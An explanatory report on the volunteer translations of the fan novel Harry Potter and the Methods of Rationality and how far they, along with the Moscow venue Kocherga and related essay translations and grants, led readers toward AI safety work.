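# Translations of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality and the path from reader to AI safety

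## The book, its author's aims and what a gateway would mean

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a long fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI). He published it free on FanFiction.Net, chapter by chapter, from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. Volunteers have translated at least parts of it into fifteen languages, according to its entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture.

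HPMOR also has a reputation as a gateway, meaning something that leads people to ideas or work they would otherwise have reached later or never. Here, the work is AI safety work, which is paid or sustained unpaid work, technical or political, that aims to reduce AI risk. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. Many people who do this work have read the book, but it is much harder to establish whether the book led them to it.

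### The story and its lessons

In J. K. Rowling's novels, an unkind aunt and uncle bring up Harry Potter. In HPMOR, his aunt Petunia has instead married an Oxford professor, and the couple have taught Harry at home with an emphasis on science. He arrives at Hogwarts at eleven, used to testing ideas by experiment and with a low opinion of how wizards run their affairs. The plot covers his first school year. He befriends Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy, investigates magic with them, and falls under the influence of Professor Quirrell, the Defence teacher, who turns out to be Voldemort.

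Yudkowsky named many chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* after ideas from psychology, economics and philosophy. The first volume of the book edition includes "The Planning Fallacy" (people underestimate how long their own projects will take) and "Positive Bias" (people look for examples that fit their guess and forget to look for ones that would refute it). The second includes "Noticing Confusion" and "Hold Off on Proposing Solutions". The characters run into these ideas as practical problems. In an early scene that TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices, quotes at length, Professor McGonagall turns into a small cat. Harry objects that this violates the conservation of energy, and demands to know how she can keep thinking with a cat-sized brain. Draco, whose father taught him to despise wizards with non-magical parents, begins to doubt what he was taught after he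 and Harry study magic scientifically.

Chapter 113, near the end of the book, leaves Harry naked, with only his wand, before Voldemort and 36 armed followers. Yudkowsky gave readers sixty hours to post a way for Harry to escape by his own efforts, and warned that the ending would be shorter and sadder if they failed. The exercise fits his stated reason for writing stories. He said in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview on Scientific American's former blog network, that nonfiction conveys knowledge while fiction conveys experience.

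### Yudkowsky, LessWrong and MIRI

In 2000, a decade before the novel, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that aimed to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By June 2015, its new executive director, Nate Soares, was describing its focus as the technical problems of long-term AI safety.

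In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing about errors of judgement for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. By 2009 he had moved to his own discussion site, LessWrong, where much early writing on AI risk appeared. His long series of essays on reasoning is called the Sequences, and many readers took it up after HPMOR. MIRI published the essays as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. In his review, *Rifts in Rationality*, the economist James Miller quotes the book's definition of rationality as "forming true beliefs and making winning decisions". The people and groups that grew up around LessWrong make up the rationalist community. It is closely linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and that funds much AI safety work.

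Yudkowsky, who founded the AI institute MIRI, spent years teaching strangers to think, and MIRI treated this as part of its work. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, the notes of a meeting with the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, MIRI's representatives explained that strategic research, community-building and rationality training had occupied the institute for most of its history. By then, other groups had taken over much of this work, including the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which members of the LessWrong community had founded in Berkeley in 2012. Yudkowsky wrote the early part of HPMOR, some 365,000 words in nine months, before those groups took over.

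### How little of it is about AI

Yudkowsky deliberately kept AI safety out of the story. In the LessWrong thread *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, from when the story had about thirty chapters, a comment plainly in the author's voice explains why he had deleted a mention of Friendly AI (his term then for AI whose goals are safe for humanity) from someone's post. He felt "fairly strongly about not mixing that into the fic", and added that people who can't stop talking about Friendly AI while discussing Harry Potter may have a problem.

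The book comes closest to AI safety late, in *Chapter 109*, where Harry and Quirrell stand before an ancient mirror. An inscription on its back looks like nonsense, but in reverse, with the spaces moved, it reads "I show not your face but your coherent extrapolated volition". The last three words are the title of Yudkowsky's paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that a Friendly AI's goal should be, roughly, whatever people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be.

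Quirrell then relates a legend. Some citizens of Atlantis foresaw the end of their world and tried to build a device powerful enough to prevent it by granting wishes. The "vastly harder task" was to keep the device from causing catastrophes of its own. Nearly everyone else thought they had more important things to do, so the few builders had little support, and Atlantis perished with the device far from complete. The passage never mentions AI, but the resemblance was obvious to anyone who knew MIRI. Readers discussing the chapter online decoded the inscription at once. One joked about an "Atlantean-MIRI", and another guessed that the whole fan base had just looked the phrase up.

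The other scene that readers connect with AI is Harry's vow. Voldemort has learned of prophecies that Harry will endanger the world, so before ordering Harry's death he makes him swear a magically binding oath never to risk destroying it. During serialisation, one reader had argued that the powerful wizards stand for AIs, and that Harry, whom nobody can redesign to follow provably safe rules, was bound to destroy everything good. On that reading, the vow is a constraint placed on a powerful mind before it can do harm. This is a fan interpretation, and another fan remembered Yudkowsky denying that anything in the book was an allegory for AI, but could not point to where he had said so.

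In a 2025 interview with Gretta, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, Yudkowsky described a hidden history in which magic repeatedly comes close to destroying civilisation, wizards cast a spell to weaken magic, and later generations find the loopholes. He did not draw the parallel with AI, which came up only in the promotion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 nonfiction book with Soares. He also said that the main thing HPMOR taught him as an author was that he was being much less clear than he thought. He had expected readers to see that Quirrell was Voldemort, but they came up with all kinds of other theories. If they could miss that, many must also have missed a backwards reference to a technical paper. Most readers therefore probably had their first real encounter with AI risk through the author's notes, the website and LessWrong rather than the novel itself.

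### Recruitment as one of the aims

Yudkowsky (2015) stated his intent most clearly in one of those notes, *Author's Note 119*, published on 10 March 2015, four days before the last chapter. He told readers that MIRI was looking for at least one new executive who could start and run complicated projects unsupervised. MIRI was also "very much looking for competent mathematicians" to work on value alignment, the problem of giving advanced AI systems the right goals. In a later aside about plans that are hard to explain briefly, he gave as an example why a Harry Potter fan fiction would be "a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists" for the value alignment work. Olympiads are national or international contests for school students in mathematics, computing or a science. The international ones in mathematics and informatics are abbreviated IMO and IOI.

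The aside shows that Yudkowsky had such recruitment in mind by 2015, five years after he began the book, but it gives no number of recruits. His other remarks on the book's origin are less strategic. He once recalled that the plot came to him while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction, and in the same note he called the work a "wacky fanfiction" of his spare time. He also asked readers there to nominate HPMOR for a Hugo, a science fiction award, and to put him in touch with Rowling about a printed edition for charity. He had also used the book to raise donations for CFAR. Recruitment was one purpose among several, and it may have become more important as the audience grew.

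Outsiders noticed early that the story could promote Yudkowsky's work. The LessWrong thread quotes a hostile fan who called it "a thinly veiled commercial for the author's blog/institute". Miller (2012), in *Singularity Rising*, made nearly the same point as praise, calling HPMOR an "excellent marketing strategy". In his account, Yudkowsky's warning of an AI apocalypse sounds like pseudoscience to a newcomer, but well-made lessons in rationality could wear down that scepticism. Miller found it "profoundly arrogant" to assume that more rational people would come round to Yudkowsky's views, but then agreed that Yudkowsky was right. Miller was sympathetic to the institute. He had given it money, and according to his Simon & Schuster author page, it had called his work "important". Still, he describes a specific mechanism, in which readers learn to trust a way of reasoning before they hear about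 AI.

Tara Isabella Burton went further in *Rational Magic*, a spring 2023 essay in The New Atlantis about people who had grown disillusioned with the rationalist community. She called the novel Yudkowsky's "primary medium for recruiting people to his cause". "Primary" is doubtful for the early years, since Overcoming Bias and LessWrong both had readers before the first chapter appeared, and Burton gives no count of recruits. She also links the novel's appeal to Harry's wish to discover the laws of magic and become a god, which she reads as the rationalist hope of becoming more than human through better thinking. A reader drawn to that hope might take up the Sequences without caring about AI at all.

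### From reader to worker

Someone who goes from HPMOR to AI safety work passes through five steps, and different kinds of evidence bear on each:

1. Getting the book. A file, a link or a printed copy reaches somebody. Print runs and download counts measure this and nothing later.
2. Reading it. At 660,000 words, it is easy to own and not finish.
3. Meeting AI risk ideas, usually outside the novel.
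4. Joining a group, such as a LessWrong meetup, an online forum or an EA society, where people know about courses, grants and jobs.
5. Doing AI safety work.

Readers drop out at each of the four steps from having the book to working on AI safety, and small differences in the share who continue greatly change how many reach the end. In an invented example, 10,000 copies lead to 16 workers if one person in five continues at each step, but to only one worker if one in ten does. We can therefore infer very little about the number of workers from a large number of copies.

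Not everyone takes the steps in this order. Many people in the early LessWrong thread discussed the site's own theories fluently while they waited for the next chapter, so they had evidently found LessWrong first. The same thread includes a request for replies from people who had come to LessWrong through the novel, and later surveys asked readers how they had arrived. Some of the novel's admirers have also ended up elsewhere. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, names Caroline Ellison among the people the novel inspired. She ran the trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse.

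Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in September 2025 that hundreds of thousands of people had read HPMOR, that it had won over many top science and engineering students, and that students at MIT privately credited it for their work on AI safety. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an entry in an archive of the blog, quotes the passage. This is second-hand testimony, and even if it is accurate and a large share of safety workers have read the book, those facts would fit three explanations.

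In the strongest sense, calling the book a "gateway" means that it changed the course of its readers' careers. A student heading for a career in pure mathematics or finance reads HPMOR, goes on to LessWrong, and ends up in a field they would otherwise never have considered. Whether the book was a gateway in this sense depends on what the same reader would have done without it.

The book may instead have sped up a course that was already likely. For example, someone who would have found the Sequences at twenty-five might find them at seventeen. The novel could then be credited with some extra years of work, which could still matter in a young field, but not with the whole career. The gain also depends on when the person read the book. A reader in 2011 had few other ways of hearing about AI risk, whereas anyone who follows the news today will come across it.

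The remaining explanation is a selection effect, meaning that HPMOR may appeal to people who would have gone into AI safety anyway. This is a serious possibility. Yudkowsky told Gretta that Harry is himself at eighteen "with all the brakes taken off", so readers who like Harry may well resemble Yudkowsky. Burton describes the commenters on LessWrong as generally people from science and engineering. Readers with other tastes might not enjoy the book. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, su3su2u1 gave it one and a half stars out of five and complained of nerd elitism.

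Suppose 60 of every 100 safety workers have read HPMOR. Whether this is evidence of the book's influence depends on how many people of the same age, education and tastes in other jobs have read it. If 60 in 100 of them have, the figure is no evidence that the book drew anyone into safety work. If only 20 have, the book probably had some effect, or else the two groups differ in some way that the comparison missed. The explanations can also all hold at once, for different readers. Individual testimony helps with part of this, because people can usually remember whether they read the novel before or after they heard of AI risk, but they can only guess what they would have done without it.

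## The translations and the people who made them

Volunteers have translated all or part of HPMOR into at least nineteen languages. The *More Info* page on the book's site, hpmor.com, lists translators for fifteen of them. There are also Swedish, Norwegian, Japanese and Latvian versions. Many of the translations are fragments. According to that page, the Romanian translation stops after one chapter and the Dutch after two.

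The chapter counts on hpmor.com are undated and come from different years. The site lists the German translation as complete because of a version that Torben Menke assembled around 2022. It still lists the Russian translation at chapter 101 of 122, although Russian readers could order the whole novel in print in 2018. Each count is best read as a minimum, since the translator had reached at least that chapter when someone last edited the entry.

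A finished translation is good evidence that somebody cared about the book. Professional translators commonly translate 2,000 to 3,000 words a day, so 660,000 words would take one of them more than a year of full-time work, and the book's translators were unpaid. But a translation only makes the book available, which is the first of the five steps from reader to AI safety worker. The list on hpmor.com doesn't give the number of readers in any language, or of readers who changed careers.

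The number of readers a translation adds also depends on how many people could already read the original. According to *Salon*, a 2007 Moscow Times article on the last Harry Potter novel, relatively few people in Russia could cope with the English text. HPMOR is harder to read than Rowling's books, so a Russian translation probably reached many people who would otherwise have missed it. A translation probably adds fewer readers in the Netherlands or Sweden, where most educated young people read English well. That may be one reason volunteers there made little progress.

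The translators are clearly committed readers. The list on hpmor.com has 59 names, 41 of them for Russian and Chinese. Most of the translators used pseudonyms, so an outsider could not easily find out how many of the 59 later worked on AI safety.

### Russian, and the custom of sharing out a book

The Russian text is at hpmor.ru. Yudkowsky's page calls it "incredible", praise it gives no other translation, and lists 24 contributors, including Jack Dilindjer, Moira, Lavash, You_know_who and someone whose pseudonym means "a drop of sense". By 2018 the translation was far enough along for volunteers to plan a three-volume printed edition of the whole novel. On 2 February 2023, Mikhail Samin, who ran the campaign for the printed edition, added a full Russian translation of HPMOR to *Translations Into Other Languages*, a user-edited list on LessWrong.

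The older Russian figure of 101 chapters matches the French and Italian figures on Yudkowsky's page. Three separate projects are unlikely to have given up at the same chapter, so all three had probably caught up with Yudkowsky while he was still writing. If so, Russian, French and Italian readers were following the book as a serial, not far behind English-speaking readers.

Yudkowsky warned readers that he might edit chapters after posting them, especially when he thought a reviewer's complaint was justified, so a translation of the unfinished book might no longer match the English. The plot also depends on clues planted years before they matter, so someone translating an early chapter in 2011 could not know which odd phrases to preserve for chapters published in 2015.

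Russian fans had shared out a much more urgent translation a few years earlier, when Rowling's seventh novel appeared in July 2007. The official translators, Sergei Ilyin and Maya Lakhuti, were not due to finish until December. The Moscow Times reported that fans divided the text among a large group, a method known as "distributed translation". Large parts of some chapters were on Russian-language websites within 24 hours.

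Those fans already had places to organise. *Oh, Those Russians!* (2007), Ksenia Prassolova's essay on Russian-language Harry Potter fandom, describes how discussion had moved from a few sites and forums to the blog services LiveJournal and diary.ru. The archive hogwartsnet.ru held much the same kinds of stories as FanFiction.Net. Fans called their community "Russian-language" rather than "Russian" because they thought of fandom as one thing with local variants. They were therefore familiar with long amateur Harry Potter stories in English and with groups that would translate them. It is unknown whether any of the people who rushed out the 2007 translation also worked on translating HPMOR.

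Dividing a translation among several people speeds up the first draft but makes more work later, because two people may translate the same spell differently or make the same character formal in one chapter and chatty in the next. Someone then has to check for these inconsistencies, and a fresh reader is more likely to notice them than the person who wrote the draft. After Russian-speaking volunteers had translated *Smarter Than Us*, Stuart Armstrong's short book on AI risk, the organiser advertised for editors who had not worked on the translation and asked each applicant to translate the synopsis as a test. The credits for HPMOR on hpmor.com do not separate translators from editors, so the 24 Russian names may cover both jobs.

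HPMOR's translators were in a different legal position from the fans who translated Rowling's seventh novel, who were competing with a publisher that had bought the Russian rights. HPMOR had no official translation, and Yudkowsky had given general permission on his site: "Anyone is welcome to steal anything from any fanfiction I write." He could not give away Rowling's rights in the characters, but translators could post their work free online without finding a publisher willing to test those rights.

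### Chinese and Hebrew

The Chinese translation has its own fan site, hpmor.xyz. *More Info* credits seventeen people with chapters 1 to 26. It credits one person, AdrienH, with 101 chapters in French and another, IlCensore, with 101 in Italian. A large team evidently doesn't guarantee a long translation, but the comparison is rough because the Chinese count may be much older than the others and some of the seventeen may have been editors.

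Chinese fans also had practice translating Harry Potter. In August 2005, Paul Frankenstein (2005) passed on the news in *China: Can Chinese fans translate Harry Potter?* that fans had put a complete translation of Rowling's newest novel online a month before the official one was due. *21世纪初两个新型读者群*, an article on how Chinese readers received the Harry Potter translations, identifies two new kinds of reader over about twenty years. Critical readers pointed out and corrected mistakes in the published Chinese text. Others posted their own translations, some even when an official version existed, and ignored complaints about copyright. Both habits suit a book like HPMOR, where a small mistake in an explanation of probability can turn a lesson into nonsense.

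There are two partial Hebrew translations and a complete one. Yudkowsky's page credits a group called HPMOR-he with chapter 1 and a translator called Yonatan with chapters 1 to 13. The edit history of LessWrong's list shows that a user named Yoav Ravid added an entry for a Hebrew website, Rationality Israel, on 19 July 2021, and that the site already had a full translation of HPMOR. The site also carries a few essays by Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Ravid's entry names no translator, so it is unclear whether the complete version includes Yonatan's chapters or somebody started again.

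The website that hosts a translation may matter as much as the text. A reader who finishes the novel in Hebrew is already on a local rationality group's website, while a reader who finishes a chapter in French on FanFiction.Net is surrounded by other Harry Potter stories.

### German, from four hands

The German version is the easiest to follow from draft to finished book, because its working files are public. Torben Menke keeps them on GitHub, a code-hosting site that tracks every change. He merged four existing fan translations, taking chapters 1 to 21 from Jost, 22 to 38 from Patneu, 39 to 78 from DieFuechsin and 79 to 122 from Schneefl0cke. Jost is presumably Jost Migenda, whom hpmor.com credits with translating the first seventeen chapters alongside Alex, Martin and Arne.

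German fans had translated much of the book more than once. Menke's list of sources includes a complete translation by Schneefl0cke, chapters 1 to 38 by Patneu, 34 to 78 by DieFuechsin, 1 to 21 by Jost and 22 to 26 by TralexHPMOR. These total 231 chapters, for a novel of 122. Some of the later translators may have reworked earlier drafts, but about a quarter of the chapters exist in three German versions. The overlap suggests enthusiasm and probably also poor coordination, since several of the translators could have saved months by dividing up the chapters, as the Russians did.

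Menke then had to make the pieces read as one book. In the source files, he placed the English original before each German paragraph so that anyone who doubts a sentence can compare the two, and marked the English so that it does not appear in the finished text. He ran the text through a spellchecker with a dictionary made for the project, and checked the grammar in Microsoft Word. He also wrote a script that looks for mistakes common in the text. Whenever someone changes a chapter, the system runs that script and then builds new PDFs and e-books. Readers can report an error by opening a ticket, or correct it themselves and submit the change.

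Menke based the layout on other fans' work, starting with a copy of an English edition that Reuben Thomas maintains for printing and adapting the design of a French edition built on the same files. Thomas invites translators to copy his files and check back occasionally for corrections.

Editing continued after the last chapter was in place. In May 2022 Menke opened an issue to reproduce the English text's special typography for emphasis, shouting and Parseltongue, the language of snakes. In October he opened another to make the translation less literal, which would mean going through the entire book again. Fans who translate alone often stay close to the English because it is safer when they are unsure of the meaning, but 660,000 words of literal translation are tiring to read.

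### The other languages

The table gives the last known extent of ten other translations. Most of the chapter counts come from *More Info* and have no date, so a translation marked as partial may now be longer.

| Language | Translator | Last known extent | Host and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | AdrienH | Partial: chapters 1–101 | FanFiction.Net, from 16 April 2011 |
| Italian | IlCensore | Partial: chapters 1–101 | Google Sites |
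| Indonesian | geobreed | Partial: chapters 1–76 | FanFiction.Net, from 22 January 2013 |
| Czech | Tersa | Partial: chapters 1–63 | archetypal.cz, page dated 5 December 2016 |
| Spanish | Rhaidot | Partial: chapters 1–40 | FanFiction.Net, from 26 July 2013 |
| Swedish | Amanda Duregård | Partial: chapters 1–10 | Site of a sceptics' association, 2018 |
| Ukrainian | Kyrylo Yatsenko and four others | No count | Own site |
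| Norwegian | No name recorded | No count | Own site |
| Japanese | No name recorded | No count | Tumblr |
| Latvian | Hermaine | No count | Kurbijkurne |

Yudkowsky's page also credits Joanna with 28 chapters in Polish, Mafagafo with eleven in Portuguese and Hexjr with six in Finnish. A second Polish translator, Forsake, retranslated the first six chapters.

The first ten chapters introduce Harry, his experiments and a few named biases, but they come long before the passages that readers connect with AI. A partial translation can still work as a sample, and a curious reader may go on in English. Duregård's ten chapters look designed for this, since they form a small book with a cover and a page of further reading at the end.

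### What to call a bias

The first difficult word for translators was "rationality", in the title. It is the name of what Yudkowsky's community practises, and translators had to decide whether their own language had a word that would attract a Harry Potter fan. The French, Spanish, Italian, Czech, Indonesian and Ukrainian titles use the direct equivalent. The Russian and Latvian titles mean "the methods of rational thinking", which describes an activity instead of an abstract quality. The Chinese title is closer to "the way of reason", and its word for "way" is *dao*, as in Daoism. Duregård's Swedish title, *Harry Potter och den vetenskapliga metoden* (2018), is the furthest from the English and means "Harry Potter and the scientific method".

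Her choice suits a sceptics' association, and a Swedish teenager will know the phrase from school. But it drops "rationality", the word that connects the novel to LessWrong, the Sequences and the rationalist community. A reader who liked the book and looked up the scientific method would find very little about Yudkowsky.

Chapter 6, titled "The Planning Fallacy" in English, poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Harry explains the fallacy with an experiment in which students gave the times by which they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure they would finish their homework. Only 13, 19 and 45 per cent finished by those times. People asked for a realistic estimate gave much the same answer as people asked to imagine that everything would go as well as possible.

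Duregård called the chapter "Fenomenet tidsoptimism", "the phenomenon of time optimism". Swedes use *tidsoptimist* in everyday speech for somebody who always thinks there is time for one more thing and so arrives late. The word is funny, and unlike "planning fallacy" it identifies the cause of the mistake. It is also milder, because it suggests a forgivable habit rather than bad reasoning. "Phenomenon" restores some of the scientific tone. Elsewhere she kept the technical language. Chapter 5 has the standard Swedish name for the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances, and chapter 8 is "Positivt bias".

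Duregård found no suitable Swedish word for some terms. In the first chapter, Harry's father says that stage magicians who seem to read minds are using "cold reading". She left the phrase in English and added a footnote explaining that the performer makes guesses about people by watching how they react to different statements. This interrupts the scene, but the reader learns the term that sceptics use.

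The scene in which Professor McGonagall turns into a cat was harder, because the joke depends on physics. In English, Harry protests that the conservation of energy follows from the form of the quantum Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's energy that determines how the system changes over time. He says that giving up the law would destroy unitarity, the requirement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes continue to add up to one, and would allow signals faster than light. Few readers of any age can follow this. In Duregård's version, Harry calls the law "the foundation of quantum mechanics" and says that without it things could travel faster than light and quantum physics' probability calculations would become useless.

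She has replaced "unitarity" with a description of what losing it would mean, which works well for readers who have never heard the word. The phrase about the foundation of quantum mechanics is less exact than the original, since Harry's point in English is that the law follows from the theory. The Swedish Harry also sounds a little less like a child reciting a textbook, so some of the comedy is lost. Footnotes on energy conservation and quantum mechanics supply some of the missing science for readers who want it.

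A translator who finishes the book must also deal with the backwards inscription in chapter 109, which refers to Yudkowsky's paper with the words "coherent extrapolated volition". English-speaking fans could look the phrase up. Russian, Hebrew or German readers can find the paper that way only if the translator chose a phrase already used in writing about AI in their language, or gave the English in a note. Otherwise the inscription seems to be more wizard's wordplay, and they have no reason to look it up.

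## What readers were offered next in their own language

People who read HPMOR in English could learn about AI risk from Yudkowsky's author's notes and LessWrong. It is unclear whether anyone translated the notes, but Russian readers had hundreds of translated essays and a meeting place in Moscow. Hebrew readers had a few essays and a regular meetup, and German readers had a collection of essays on reasoning. There is no documented next step for readers of the Chinese translation.

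### Essays to read after the novel

In July 2021 the Hebrew site with the complete novel also had four essays, according to LessWrong's list of translations. Two were by Yudkowsky, "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" and "The Fallacy of Gray", and two were by Scott Alexander, "Conflict vs Mistake" and "Meditations on Moloch". Only "Meditations on Moloch", a long essay on how competition can leave everybody worse off, discusses AI, turning to superintelligence near the end.

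Some Hebrew readers may never have seen those essays. A small program on GitHub, *hpmor heb downloader*, downloads the chapters, not yet fully edited, from Google Drive and joins them into one Word file. The program's description gives the address of the translation project's site, but someone who got the file from a friend might not know about the site.

Israeli readers could join LessWrong Israel, which has met in Tel Aviv since about 2013, usually in Google's offices. Its meetings include some EA content, and a separate EA group meets in the same building. It is unknown how many members of either group found it through HPMOR.

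Volunteers other than the novel's translators set up lesswrong.ru, which hosts the Russian essays. In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (August 2018), the Moscow organiser Vyacheslav Matyuhin reported that volunteers had translated a few hundred posts from the Sequences and other sources, and that the site had about 800 unique visitors a day. There was also a wiki with more than 100 articles, and a page on the social network VK with 13,000 followers. The book catalogue LiveLib lists an amateur Russian translation of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the collected Sequences, with AI risk among its topics. A Russian reader could therefore go from the novel to Yudkowsky's views on AI without knowing English. It is unclear whether readers could learn about any of this from hpmor.ru, which hosts the novel.

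LessWrong.ru relies partly on English posts for current AI safety discussion. Its news page, *Новости LessWrong.com* ("LessWrong.com news"), republishes posts from the main site untranslated. In 2026 these included advice for people who run AI safety groups and a technical post about making an AI agent hand control to a mentor in certain situations. Someone who finished HPMOR in Russian because their English was poor would find these posts very hard to read.

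German readers had more than a dozen of Yudkowsky's essays in translation, and the project page for the translations belonged to the Giordano Bruno Stiftung Schweiz, a Swiss humanist foundation. LessWrong's old wiki lists titles including "Hindsight Bias", "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" and "Politics is the Mind-Killer". These essays are about reasoning, so a reader would still have had to read further to reach AI risk. There is no record of the German novel itself directing readers to further material, and it is unclear whether Menke's edition or the earlier drafts point to the essays.

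Chinese is not among the languages on LessWrong's list, but this is only weak evidence that Chinese readers had nothing to move on to in their own language. Users of an English-language site keep the list and could easily miss a discussion group on a Chinese platform. The fan site hpmor.xyz may also have links of its own. However, if the translation stopped at chapter 26, as stated on Yudkowsky's page, Chinese readers had to switch to English to find out how the story ended.

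Portuguese also has AI safety material but very little of the novel, with only eleven chapters of HPMOR on record. In January 2023 Renata Azevedo added a Portuguese translation of *AI Safety from First Principles* to the LessWrong list. It is a direct introduction to the argument that advanced AI may be dangerous, and would make a good next step for a reader of HPMOR.

### Kocherga and the people who came for their books

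Kocherga ("fireplace poker") was a venue in a Moscow semi-basement. Matyuhin joined the city's LessWrong group in 2013 and found it a room at Yandex, the internet company where he worked. Attendance grew from eight or ten people to thirty or forty by mid-2014. Kocherga's other founder told HSE, a Moscow university, that the two of them decided in 2015 to open a space for the group, which until then had met wherever it could.

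They ran it as an "anticafe", where visitors pay by the minute and get the tea, biscuits and events for free. By 2018 it was hosting 40 to 50 events a month, including a weekly club for reading the Sequences. More than 150 people had taken its paid courses in applied rationality, which drew heavily on CFAR's techniques.

Kocherga's clearest link with HPMOR readers was the printed edition. In August 2018, while the crowdfunding campaign was still running, Matyuhin hoped for a large influx of visitors in September because Kocherga would be the main place to collect the books. The organisers later handed out around 5,000 copies to 3,000 people, according to *Kocherga's leaflet* (2019), a LessWrong post by the leaflet's designer. The designer wrote that most of these people "just know HPMoR" and know little about LessWrong or EA.

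This was an organiser's impression, not a survey, but it bears on whether the book mainly circulated among people already in the rationalist community. If most of the 3,000 had never had much to do with LessWrong, the novel reached them before the community did.

The organisers included a folded leaflet with every set. It listed Kocherga's events and showed a graph about the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. The leaflet was meant to promote Kocherga, rationality and EA. The designer did not mention AI risk among these aims, so a reader who followed the leaflet would probably have come across it later, through a talk, the Sequences or other members.

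The leaflet's designer said readers liked it, but how many came back matters more. Kocherga kept unusually good records for measuring this. Its receptionists logged every visit, regulars had cards with a personal number, and a chat program collected the attendance at each event. Matyuhin had planned to use the card data to study how many visitors returned, but had not done so by August 2018. No count of members who came through HPMOR has been published.

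Kocherga had at least 150 different visitors a month before the books arrived, so even a modest response should have been noticeable. If one in fifty of the 3,000 people had become regulars, there would have been 60 more. The later figures are too rough to show whether this happened. In spring 2019 a funder put attendance at rationality events at roughly 100 a week, and in 2021 Matyuhin reported 100 to 120 registrations a week. These figures are similar but hard to compare, because the 2021 events were on Zoom and people often register for online events without attending. Space also limited attendance at the venue, where the largest room held at most forty people.

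The typical week at Kocherga that Matyuhin described in 2018 had sessions on planning for failure, combinatorics and nonviolent communication, but none on AI. In 2016 five or six members tried to start an EA group. Matyuhin recalled that those who thought AI safety was "the one true cause" mostly wanted to study mathematics and computer science and eventually move abroad to work for MIRI or a similar organisation. Others preferred local causes, and the group did not last. In Saint Petersburg, Alexey Ivanov was organising AI safety meetups by 2018.

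A path from Russian rationality groups towards AI safety work therefore existed before anybody printed the Russian HPMOR. Some of those who followed it may have read the novel online, but Matyuhin didn't give the novel as the reason for their interest.

The reading club continued after the first rush of book collectors. In Kocherga's *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong"), the club's shared notes, members wrote down what they would now do differently, what they had not understood and what they disagreed with. An entry from August 2020 covers an essay by Alexander, and the file links to separate notes on the first two volumes of Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Any reader who came for the novel and stayed with the club was reading his nonfiction closely.

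The organisers closed the venue during the COVID-19 pandemic and continued online for about two years. Matyuhin left Russia after the war in Ukraine began, and later shut the remaining chats and archived the website. Second-hand sets may still contain a leaflet for the venue.

### A grant that cited the novel

Kocherga was short of money for most of its existence. In August 2018 Matyuhin reported that it had been losing between $1,000 and $3,000 a month, which he had mostly covered from his savings. By February 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Meta Fund, which supported EA community projects, had each turned down an application. A member of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports a lot of AI safety work, then commented under the leaflet post that Kocherga should apply there.

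Kocherga received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, in a round worth $875,150 in total. *April 2019* (2019), the fund's account of the round, includes an entry on the grant by Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong. He found the Russian rationality community "surprisingly big", and took this as a sign that some of its organisers were competent and that it might have room to grow. His list of the community's achievements began with its translations of the Sequences and HPMOR, followed by the crowdfunding campaign, which by his count had distributed more than 7,000 copies. He listed Kocherga after these.

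Habryka used HPMOR mainly as evidence about the organisers. A funder might reasonably back people who had finished the translation and got thousands of books to buyers. He did not argue that the novel's Russian readers were moving into AI safety. He was somewhat concerned that he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, though he expected the language barrier to explain much of this.

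His general opinion of the book was much higher. In the same document, he recommended a grant to MIRI and credited it with HPMOR, LessWrong, the Sequences, CFAR and other projects. He considered these some of the main reasons that a community working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) existed. He knew many of the people involved, so his opinion is informed, but it covers all of these projects together. We can't infer from it what would have happened with LessWrong and the Sequences but without the novel.

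Habryka also described Kocherga as financially self-sustaining, which is hard to reconcile with the losses Matyuhin had reported eight months earlier. He wrote that he would want to talk more with the organisers before making more grants of this kind. So his write-up is better evidence of why the Fund was interested than of how Kocherga was doing.

Two years later, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, the researcher Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed how the Fund's grantees had done and rated the Moscow grant "as successful as expected". By Matyuhin's account, the money had kept Kocherga open until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere relied largely on that account and noted that the project was difficult for a non-Russian to evaluate. He also thought the case for its impact had changed little in three years. The rating is evidence that the venue survived and stayed active,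 but nobody had counted how many of its visitors had gone into AI safety work, whether they came through HPMOR or not.

### How far readers needed a local path

Habryka expected that, on the problems he felt able to judge, the vast majority of intellectual progress would happen in the English-speaking world. He cared about how talent could get there from Russia, and he hoped the grant would strengthen the connection. On this view, a Russian group is useful to AI safety largely because it leads people to join English-speaking ones, and readers with good English could skip the Russian group.

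LessWrong users were arguing about this by the early 2010s. In the thread *less wrong and non native english speakers*, a user called prase agreed that English was among the most important skills for almost everybody, but doubted that this included the fluency needed to read philosophy articles. Another user, steven0461, suggested that the main benefit of translations might be that people searching Google for key terms in their own language would find them. That benefit would extend to people who can read English but search in another language.

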